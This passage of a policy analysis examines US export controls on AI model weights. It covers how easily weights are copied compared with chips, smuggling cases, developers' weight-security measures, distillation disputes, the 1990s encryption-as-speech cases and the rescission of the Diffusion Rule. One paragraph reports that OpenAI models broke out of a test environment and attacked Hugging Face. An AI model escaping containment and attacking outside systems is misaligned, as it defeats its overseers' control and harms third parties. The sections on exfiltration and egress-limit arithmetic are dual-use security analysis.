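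Some of those companies might have chosen to rely less on American chips. *Throwing Away the Toaster* observes that cloud providers in Southeast Asia want to sell to China, the region's largest customer, and would consider Huawei chips if using them made that possible. The article made this point about restrictions on renting and selling chips, but it applies more strongly to 734.9(l), under which the choice of chip determined whether the finished model was subject to US control for as long as anyone used it.

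In January 2025, BIS relied mainly on the premise that training at this scale required advanced chips, most of which it could claim jurisdiction over. That premise weakens as other countries learn to make such chips without US technology, and the rule gave them and their customers a reason to move away from US technology faster. The May 2025 guidance on Huawei chips partly addressed this problem by making the most obvious alternative legally risky. According to *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the guidance could discourage purchases of Huawei chips, particularly in countries that wish to align with US policy. However, those countries were already the least likely to switch to Huawei chips.

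## How easily weights move compared with chips

Section 734.9(l) tied weights to the chips that produced them, but weights are much harder to track. Someone can copy a model's weights out of a building in about an hour, while the chips that trained it stay there for years.

### One cluster and one drive

Developers often store each of a model's weights, also called parameters, in 16 bits, or two bytes. A model with 10^12 weights is then a 2-terabyte file. A line that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, can transfer the file in about 27 minutes if nothing else is using the line. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection needs about 44 hours. If the owner first quantizes the model to 4 bits per weight, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and the data-centre line can transfer it in under seven minutes.

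Training takes far longer. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For this model, 10^26 operations allow for about 17 trillion tokens, which is a plausible amount for a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a theoretical maximum of about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. Chips spend part of any run waiting for data, so assume that each achieves 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. With 30,000 chips, the training time is

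10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 96 days.

The estimate of the cluster's physical size is based on servers that each hold eight chips, weigh 130 kilograms, draw 10 kilowatts and cost $300,000, which is roughly true of Nvidia's own H100 servers. These figures exclude cooling, cabling and the building.

| | The cluster | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 30,000 chips in 3,750 servers | One portable drive |
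| Weight | About 490 tonnes | Under 100 grams |
| Power demand | About 38 megawatts | A few watts while copying |
| Price | About $1.1 billion | A few hundred dollars |
| Time | 96 days to train the model | 27 minutes to send it |

With faster chips, the cluster could be smaller, but the comparison wouldn't change much. If each chip were five times as fast, the developer would still need 6,000 of them to finish in the same time.

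### The suitcases in Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article from June 2025, describes a Chinese company that took its data abroad because it could not easily bring advanced chips to China. According to the article, four of the company's engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The company, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers to train a model, and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters.

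According to the Journal, the drives held 80 terabytes altogether, or about 1.3 terabytes each, which is an ordinary size. Some retellings make the shipment sixty times larger. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* puts 80 terabytes on each drive, for a total of about 4.8 petabytes.

The engineers carried the 80 terabytes of data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits per second, it would have taken about 74 days. The results were much smaller. If they came to 400 gigabytes, sending them to Beijing over the same connection would have taken about nine hours. The engineers had spread the drives over four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, but customs officers still had a far better chance of finding the training data than of finding the model when it left the country.

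The company had used the same data centre since July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited the users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked it to work through a Malaysian entity. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. A rule based on the customer's ultimate parent would have depended on someone finding out who owned that holding company. When BIS justified worldwide chip licensing in January 2025, it cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, but this company could use the data centre's chips without buying any.

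Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Huang and Lin noted that several layers of intermediaries usually separate Chinese users from American chipmakers, so it is unclear whether anyone is breaking US rules.

The January 2025 control on weights would almost certainly not have covered this model. The Journal did not report how many chips each server held or how long the training took. If each server held eight chips, the company had 2,400. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, they would have needed more than three years to reach the control's threshold of 10^26 operations. The engineers had at most about 14 weeks between their arrival and the article, enough for roughly 8 × 10^24 operations, or a twelfth of the threshold. Chips five times as fast would have reached only about 4 × 10^25 in that time. Earlier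 training of the same model would also count toward the threshold, but the company would have needed about eleven more runs of this size to reach it.

Timing would also have been a problem, because BIS did not require compliance until 15 May 2025 and announced that same month that it was withdrawing the rule.

The chip limits in the same rule came closer. If the servers held H100s, their combined TPP was about 38 million, more than the 26.9 million that a Malaysian buyer could have imported in a year under the exception for small quantities. A larger purchase would have involved BIS. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that foreign buyers would have had to accept conditions on how they used the chips, possibly including a ban on access by Chinese companies. Those limits would have done little about chips already in Malaysia,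 where this company had been training since the previous summer.

A lower threshold for weights, such as 5 × 10^24 operations, would have required the engineers to get a license before taking the results to Beijing. To enforce that requirement, BIS would still have had to stop a file that fits on one drive.

### Smuggled servers

People also smuggle chips in large quantities, even though clusters are heavy. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, and two other people connected with the company. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. They did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct violated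 its policies. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) mentions that a Super Micro contractor has since been convicted, but this is unconfirmed.

At $300,000 each, $510 million buys 1,700 servers containing 13,600 chips in total. If the buyers put them all in one place, the chips could complete the 10^26-operation training run in about seven months. The estimate depends on the server price, and newer servers cost more but compute faster.

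Known chip-smuggling cases vary widely in size. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips to China, including at least 50 of the advanced H200 model (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Their front company had called itself a realtor. On 8 December the Justice Department announced another case, Operation Gatekeeper, on the same day that President Trump announced Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

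The Super Micro case and the October arrest together involve about $810 million of alleged shipments to China, or around 22,000 chips at the assumed price, somewhat fewer than in the cluster in the table. Prosecutors count only what they think they can prove, so total smuggling must be higher, perhaps much higher. Even so, moving hardware that might train one model at the threshold took two large alleged schemes, while a single person could carry the finished model.

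Missing hardware also gives investigators something to look for. The FBI says the Super Micro defendants set up fake equipment so that auditors would find the expected inventory. A person who copies weights does not need a decoy, because the original file is still there. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes relabelled goods, transit through Southeast Asia and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. The Commerce Department can also respond to a smuggling route by watching the countries along it. By December 2026 it had said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licenses, with an exception linked to US headquarters.

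Nvidia says that diverting its servers is "a losing proposition" because it provides no service or support for diverted servers. The company has an interest in making that argument, and if the indictment is right, some buyers still bought $510 million worth of servers without support. But smuggling seems to have become harder. People in the industry told Huang and Lin in 2025 that pressure on smugglers was one reason Chinese developers had begun taking their data abroad to use chips there.

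### Keeping the weights in

The 27-minute transfer requires read access to the file, which developers try to limit. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry about how to protect weights. At that time it knew of one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

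RAND defined five security levels, each by the attackers it could probably stop. A developer at level 3 could stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees, and one at level 4 could stop most routine operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 was for stopping the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND concluded that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed sharply. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

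RAND expected the weight files of frontier models to keep growing, which would make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. File size doesn't protect know-how, since an engineer can remember a model's architecture and take it to a new job. A later RAND study found the techniques behind AI progress far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

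Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began using the size of its weights as a defence in May 2025. It limited how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored, so that its security systems can detect and block an unusually large transfer. The limits, which Anthropic called preliminary, were among more than 100 controls. Another required two people to authorize access to the weights.

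If an attacker who has broken in can send out only 1 megabit per second without raising an alarm, sending the 2-terabyte file takes 185 days, almost twice as long as it took to train the model. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits would cut this to 46 days, so the developer has to set the limit on outgoing data with a smaller file in mind than the one it stores.

Limiting everything that leaves the company is harder, because customers need their answers. If ten million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the developer sends out 400 gigabytes of text daily. Five days of that traffic is as much data as the weights. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought developers could impose them without much harm to legitimate use, while others considered them ineffective and very burdensome for users. Which side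 is right probably depends on how well a developer can separate the machines that hold weights from customer traffic.

BIS recognised in the Diffusion Rule that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign users well. Each additional site holds another copy to protect.

Anthropic aimed its 2025 controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so the controls are closer to RAND's level 3 than to level 5. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much stronger the protection has become since then. Anthropic redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The company does disclose some incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it reported one in August 2026 that it had contained within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody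 took model weights.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI paused some research that involved running code or reaching the internet in response, and it has since raised the security requirements for the environments where it trains and tests models. It says meeting them has been very expensive and has delayed research. Security that keeps thieves out of a cluster would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because it started inside OpenAI's own systems.

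### What a thief can do with a copy

A thief who gets the weights also needs the model's architecture and chips to run it on. RAND thought it might be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Running one copy does not take many chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights fill 25 of them. Four servers with 32 chips in total cost about $1.2 million and leave some room for working data. After quantization to 4 bits, the model fits on one server.

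Serving many people takes far more chips. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 for this model. A thief serving the ten million customers in the earlier example would need 2 × 10^23 operations a day, which would keep about 5,800 chips busy around the clock at the efficiency assumed for training. Real services tend to be less efficient and need spare capacity for busy hours. However, many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of chips needed.

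Chip controls still limit a company that wants to build a national service on a stolen model, or an intelligence agency that wants to read everything a population writes. They do much less to stop a small group that wants help with a chemical weapon, because a few servers may be enough. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and considered it "eminently feasible" to abuse stolen weights without restrictions or monitoring.

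A stolen model also falls behind newer ones. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing the computing power and data behind their largest models by several multiples each year. If the number of training operations triples annually, the newest models will use nine times as many operations as a model stolen on its release day two years earlier. The thief can train the stolen model further, but that takes chips.

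BIS counted delay as a benefit of its rule because it wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the most advanced weights spread around the world. By that reasoning, holding weights back for two years is useful even if they eventually spread. The argument is strong for commercial and military competition, where a country's position depends on how its models compare with other countries'. It is weaker for weapons, because any instructions a model can give for making a nerve agent work just as well after a better model is released, although governments may have used the delay to prepare.

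### Learning from a model's answers

Other developers can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

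In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month to the House Select Committee on China, according to Just Security.

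None of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusations as part of a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was looking into whether Chinese companies had trained their models on American ones, which he called "IP theft". The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about whether companies such as Moonshot depend on distillation as heavily as their accusers claim.

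Anthropic says it used account and network data to identify the companies with high confidence, and that other companies confirmed some of the identifications. It has not published enough for outsiders to check the attribution. It also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported chip export controls. These facts don't make the accusation false. Even if everyone accepted the reported number of exchanges, it would not show how much the Chinese models gained from them.

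Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because doing it at scale requires advanced chips, but a rough calculation only partly supports this. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the collection would be about 128 gigabytes of text, a sixteenth of the size of the weights in the earlier example. Training a 10^12-parameter model on that text once would take about 2 × 10^23 operations, which the 300 rented servers in Malaysia could perform in a little over two days.

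That is very little computing compared with 10^26 operations. However, the developer must already have a capable model to train, and building that model takes most of the chips. Some uses of the answers also require much more computing than a single pass through the text. Chip limits therefore restrict which companies can make good use of distillation, but they do little to stop a company that already has a strong model.

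Distillation also has an advantage over theft, because it can draw on models released later, while a thief gets only the version stolen. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The Diffusion Rule would not have covered these exchanges because it did not regulate interfaces. Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it accused the three companies of breaking its own terms of service and regional restrictions. Under a training test, the new model would belong to the place where its developer trained it. A storage test would show only that Claude's weights had not moved. A delivery test would cover distillation only if it counted Claude's answers as the thing delivered.

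## Published weights and the encryption precedent

The January 2025 control did not cover published weights, so a developer that BIS restricted from sending closed weights to a customer in Jakarta could still post the same weights online for anyone to download. In the 1990s, by contrast, the United States restricted the online publication of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It treated posting the software online as an export, then gave up most of that control in 2000 while researchers were challenging it in court.

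### A munition anyone could copy

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and users abroad soon had copies. Encryption software was then on the US Munitions List along with weapons, so exporting it required a license from the State Department. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and a conviction would not have removed the copies already abroad.

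In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which buyers could take abroad. Anyone with a scanner and enough time could turn the pages back into a working program, and volunteers in Europe did so in 1997 with the printed code of a later version.

President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996. Commerce's rules normally exempted publicly available software, so the move could have freed PGP from those controls. Clinton prevented this with Executive Order 13026 (reprinted as *Title 3 CFR 13026*), which told Commerce to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not to treat it as "technology", the category for know-how. In a memorandum of the same day (Clinton 1996, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), he wanted Commerce to treat both source code, which people write and read, and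 object code, which computers run, as products because a computer can easily turn the first into the second.

The Commerce Department published its rules in the Federal Register (1996) that December. Under these rules, posting encryption software where foreigners could download it counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions to keep them out. The usual exceptions for software that was public, or that foreigners could already get elsewhere, did not apply. Printed source code remained exempt, though the government reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan.

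### What the courts held

Daniel Bernstein had run into the older State Department rules as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Those rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd and wrote a program, Snuffle, that turned any such function into an encryption system. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the code, a paper about it and a set of English instructions, although it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

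Bernstein sued, and continued his case after encryption export controls moved to the Commerce Department. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a district judge ruled in August 1997 that the encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She suspended her injunction while the government appealed.

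In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district court's ruling by two to one. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. Since code could be expression, the licensing system had to meet the standards for prior restraints. It failed because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not ask a court to review a refusal.

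The ruling was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and said that much of it "surely is not". It gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had submitted evidence about the expressive uses of object code.

The dissenting judge accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought most people who received encryption code wanted only to encrypt their messages. He regarded exporting it as conduct, like supplying a machine, and would have let Bernstein challenge only how the rules applied to him. One judge in the majority conceded that this view had some validity and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

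The Ninth Circuit's May 1999 ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* lasted less than five months. On 30 September the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. The larger panel never ruled on the question that opinion had decided.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a license but might need one to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot.

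However, Junger did not win the right to post his code. The Sixth Circuit said that courts must still consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it, and national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The court did not decide whether national security outweighed that interest here, and sent the case back to the lower court because Commerce had changed the rules in the meantime.

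A third challenger, Phil Karn, had tried to export a disk of encryption code that the government already let people export as a book. Camp's *Code as Speech* notes that Karn's case also went back to a lower court after a change in the law. None of the three cases produced a lasting appellate ruling on whether the government could require a license to put encryption code online.

### The relaxation of 2000

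The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, announced new rules in January that relaxed its restrictions on publicly available source code, including code on the internet. It also let companies export commercial source code to businesses abroad under a license exception. Foreign employees of American companies no longer needed export licenses to work on encryption in the United States.

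The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* mentions the "open source" approach to software development as one reason for the change. Developers could export unrestricted source code without prior review if they did not require a fee or royalty for commercial products made with it.

Even then, a program's compiled object code could remain controlled when its source code was not. BIS later removed publicly available encryption object code from the EAR if the corresponding source code met the conditions of the exception. Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* quotes the agency's reasoning that anybody could already download such software without restriction.

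The lawsuits and American software companies, which were losing foreign customers, probably both helped bring about the relaxation. BIS never abandoned the principle behind Clinton's order. The control list it reprinted in the Diffusion Rule in 2025 still includes a note that encryption software is controlled because of its functional capacity, not any informational value.

### Publication under ECCN 4E091

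BIS classified model weights as technology, a classification Clinton had told Commerce not to use for encryption. The ordinary exclusion for published technology therefore applied, and BIS confirmed this in Note 1 to ECCN 4E091.

BIS gave practical reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Small research groups used open weights to study safety, and small companies had built some of the leading translation applications with them. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", leaving open the possibility of controlling publication later.

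Note 1 also excluded models derived from published weights, up to a limit on the additional training. The control list, which is the binding text, set that limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher, and Perkins Coie, a law firm, reports the same figures. In the preamble, BIS instead gave 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives 10^25 operations or 10 percent.

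It is less clear what the 25 percent is a percentage of. The text refers to the operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number. One defines an operation, which suggests a percentage of all the operations used to train the derived model. The other sets a floor based on the best published model. The floor seems the better reading. The entry covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and a quarter of that is 2.5 × 10^25. If the percentage referred to the model's own total, the fixed figure could never be the higher of the two, and BIS would have had no reason to include it.

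On that reading, the error in the preamble could have mattered. Suppose the best open model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a company privately trained it for another 2.2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The company would have exceeded the preamble's limit but not the control list's, so it could have exported the result without a license.

BIS's rule for counting training operations also depended on publication when a developer trained one model on another's output. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data and, if that model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it. For example, if a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, largely on unpublished answers from a closed model that had taken 9 ×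 10^25 to train, the total was at least 1.2 × 10^26, which brought the new model into the entry. If the first model's weights had been published, the developer would have added only the operations used to generate the answers.

This rule would have been hard to apply to the distillation that Anthropic alleged in February 2026. A company that secretly collected Claude's answers would not know how many operations had gone into Claude, so it could not calculate its own total. It could also have avoided the calculation by publishing the new weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with their main models.

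### The floor in Note 2

BIS did not want to control closed models when equally good open ones were available, reasoning that someone planning an attack has no incentive to steal a model weaker than one anyone can download. Note 2 therefore excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model. "An aggregate of widely used benchmarks" would determine what counted as a match.

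The floor was therefore the number of operations needed to reproduce the best open model's abilities, which could be much lower than the number its developer had used. Better open models would raise the floor. More efficient training methods would reduce the operations needed, but BIS said the floor "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". A company that had classified its model as free of controls could otherwise have lost that status whenever somebody published a better training method.

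The table follows the floor through a series of invented events. Each row starts from the one above it.

| Event | Operations needed to match the best open model | Floor | Closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Controlled |
| A developer publishes a much better open model | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free |
| Researchers publish a method that halves the operations needed | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free |
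| A better open model appears, which would have needed 5 × 10^26 by the old methods | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free |
| Another appears, which would have needed 8 × 10^26 by the old methods | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | Free |

In the third row, the sentence about algorithmic improvements kept the closed model from coming back under control. It prevented efficiency gains from lowering the floor, but those gains could still stop the floor from rising, as in the fourth row.

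In the preamble, BIS described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The note measured training operations instead, but more operations don't always produce a more powerful model. After the new method appears in the third row, a closed developer could use it to train a model with 2.8 × 10^26 operations. That model would be as good as one that took 5.6 × 10^26 by the old methods, and well ahead of the best open model, yet it would not need a license. Another developer might use 3.5 × 10^26 operations inefficiently and produce a model weaker than the open one. BIS would have required a license to export that model even though, by BIS's own reasoning, nobody would bother to steal it.

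Two models published in 2024 suggest that the second problem was more likely. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta published that July, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3, published in December, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks.

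DeepSeek had also published its methods. The floor was therefore probably nearer to 3 × 10^24 than to 3 × 10^25 when the rule took effect, and either figure was too far below 10^26 to exempt any closed model. Open developers could keep improving for a long time without changing that, as long as they did so by training more efficiently. Both open and closed models have improved enormously since, so these figures apply only to the time when the rule took effect.

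*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the exclusion a ratchet because better open models would free more closed ones from control. The essay is right about the direction, since BIS allowed the threshold for control to rise but not fall. But it relies on the "less powerful" wording in the preamble. Under the control list's wording, the exclusion would not have expanded at first, and would then have expanded more slowly than the essay suggests.

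### Foreign open weights and the frontier gap

A week after the Diffusion Rule took effect, DeepSeek published R1, an open model built on V3. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of o1, one of OpenAI's best closed models. The release was a strong example for critics of controls on closed weights. If a Chinese company gives away a model nearly as good as the best American one, an American license requirement keeps little from China, and customers who are denied the American weights can build on the Chinese ones.

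The critics can also point out that closed developers rarely send their weights to anyone. BIS itself assessed that developers held the most advanced closed weights closely. On this view, the license requirement would mostly have burdened companies that wanted to serve foreign customers from foreign data centres, because people stealing weights would not apply for a license.

BIS had already accepted part of this argument. It left models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations uncontrolled because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It expected foreign models to keep improving, and said this would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier ineffective. It wanted to protect the lead of the best closed models over anything a person could download. It could also answer the point about theft, because the license exception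 for closed weights came with security conditions for storing them abroad.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long closed models stay ahead of open ones. Suppose the number of operations used to train the best closed models triples each year, and open developers reach the same level 18 months later with no change in efficiency. The best closed model then uses about five times as many training operations as the best open one, and a control on its weights is useful for a year and a half. If open developers are only six months behind, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and the control is useful for half a year.

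Six months could still be valuable if defenders use the time to fix software flaws that the new model can find. The time is worth less if governments do nothing with it, or if an open model already gives an attacker enough help. A benchmark gap does not show whether an open model gives enough help, because a model can be far behind on mathematics and still be good enough to help someone make a particular weapon.

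BIS could not control how long the lead lasted. Any developer, American or foreign, could end it by publishing a frontier model, and the rule gave closed developers a small additional reason to publish. Few would have done so, since they sell access to their models. But a control on closed weights works only while the leading developers want to keep their weights closed. If a government could not rely on that, it would have to restrict publication itself.

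### Can weights be speech?

Requiring a license to publish weights would revive the 1990s dispute over whether export controls on publishing encryption code violated the First Amendment. BIS avoided that dispute in 2025 by not requiring a license for published weights. A developer that sends closed weights to a customer under a confidentiality agreement has a much weaker free-speech claim than Bernstein had when he tried to publish his encryption code.

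Courts protected source code because people read it, which they don't do with model weights. Weights seem more like object code, whose protection the Ninth Circuit left undecided, but unlike object code, they are not compiled from readable source. The nearest equivalent to that source is the training data and training program, which a government could leave unrestricted while controlling the weights.

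A large model's weights would be much harder to publish as a printed book than encryption code was. Bernstein's whole program took up fewer than four pages. A model with 10^12 weights would fill a billion pages, or two million 500-page volumes, if a printer set each 16-bit weight as four characters and fitted 1,000 weights on a page.

There are some grounds for treating weights as more than a machine. Researchers who study how models work share weights and publish findings about what particular groups of them do, so the file is part of a scientific exchange even if they examine it with software. The court in *Bernstein* relied heavily on cryptographers' statements about how they used code, and a litigant could collect similar statements from these researchers. The Sixth Circuit also noted that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and nonsense verse, so a work need not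 state a clear message. A developer could argue that it chose what its model should and should not output, much as an editor does. BIS also classified weights as technology, a category from which Clinton had excluded encryption because he did not want the government to treat encryption as information.

I doubt this is enough to give weights the same protection as source code. Researchers are a small fraction of the people who download a model, and most of the others want it to write or program for them. The dissent in *Bernstein* made the same point about encryption, and it applies more strongly to weights. But the majority refused to let "one drop of direct functionality" cancel the protection of something that was also expression. A court that followed this reasoning might protect publication by researchers without protecting every transfer of weights.

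The government could win even if weights counted as speech. Under the test in *Junger*, it would have to show that publication causes a real harm and that the restriction would reduce it. Evidence that a model gives substantial help with biological weapons would strongly support the first point. The second would be hard to show if a comparable foreign model was already available for download. A rule with an exclusion like Note 2 would therefore be easier to defend than a flat ban, particularly if the exclusion compared models by their capabilities rather than by the number of operations used to train them.

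The licensing procedure would also matter. The *Bernstein* majority objected to the encryption rules' open-ended discretion, lack of a deadline and lack of judicial review. A government could fix all three by writing a better rule, but a presumption of denial like the one BIS used for closed weights would make that rule harder to defend.

First Amendment protections would mainly help people in the United States. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a developer in Hangzhou could not rely on them. An American who reposted that developer's weights could still claim protection, because the Ninth Circuit treated the right as the speaker's own, even when the audience was foreign.

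Courts have also suggested that the government may stop a publication that would directly and immediately endanger national security, though the government did not make that argument against Bernstein. The Ninth Circuit cited a 1979 case in which a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information. To stop a release of model weights this way, the government would have to learn of the plan and get to court before the upload.

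## The rescission and the 2026 rule on rented computing power

BIS gave up its control on closed weights before any developer had to comply, so it never had to defend the control in court. The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to meet its requirements. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that it had told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) dates the announcement to 12 May.

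BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, but both took a long time. The administration withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule that mainly concerns renting chips in foreign data centres.

### Objections to the chip quotas

The Commerce Department argued in May 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported the reactions. Nvidia and AMD, which sell the chips, had argued that the limits could push countries to buy from China instead. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told a Senate hearing the week before that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission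 welcomed the withdrawal. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, wanted EU countries to be able to buy advanced chips without limits, and said these countries were an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk.

The AI developer Anthropic publicly supported the rule. In April 2025 it urged the government to keep the country tiers and lower the number of chips buyers outside the allied list could import without a license.

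Supporters and critics were arguing about chips. Nvidia does not sell weights, and the Commission's complaint was about access to hardware. Wiley Rein lists the weights control among the rule's provisions, but the objections it reports, about competitiveness and innovation, are to the rule as a whole.

Some of those objections also apply to weights. The license exception for closed weights used the same list of allies as the one for chips, so Polish developers had as much reason to object as Polish data centre operators did. BIS could have answered that complaint by adding countries to the list. The argument that buyers would turn to China is weaker for closed weights, because developers were selling few copies of them. BIS seems to have dropped the weights control because it was part of an unpopular rule about chips, without publicly deciding whether closed weights should need a license.

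### Eighteen months unenforced

From May 2025 to November 2026 the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce it. Since late 2023 exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. For the chips where this requirement mattered most, the Diffusion Rule moved it into the same section as the rule's new worldwide license requirement. When BIS suspended the new requirement, exporters could not tell whether it had also suspended the old one.

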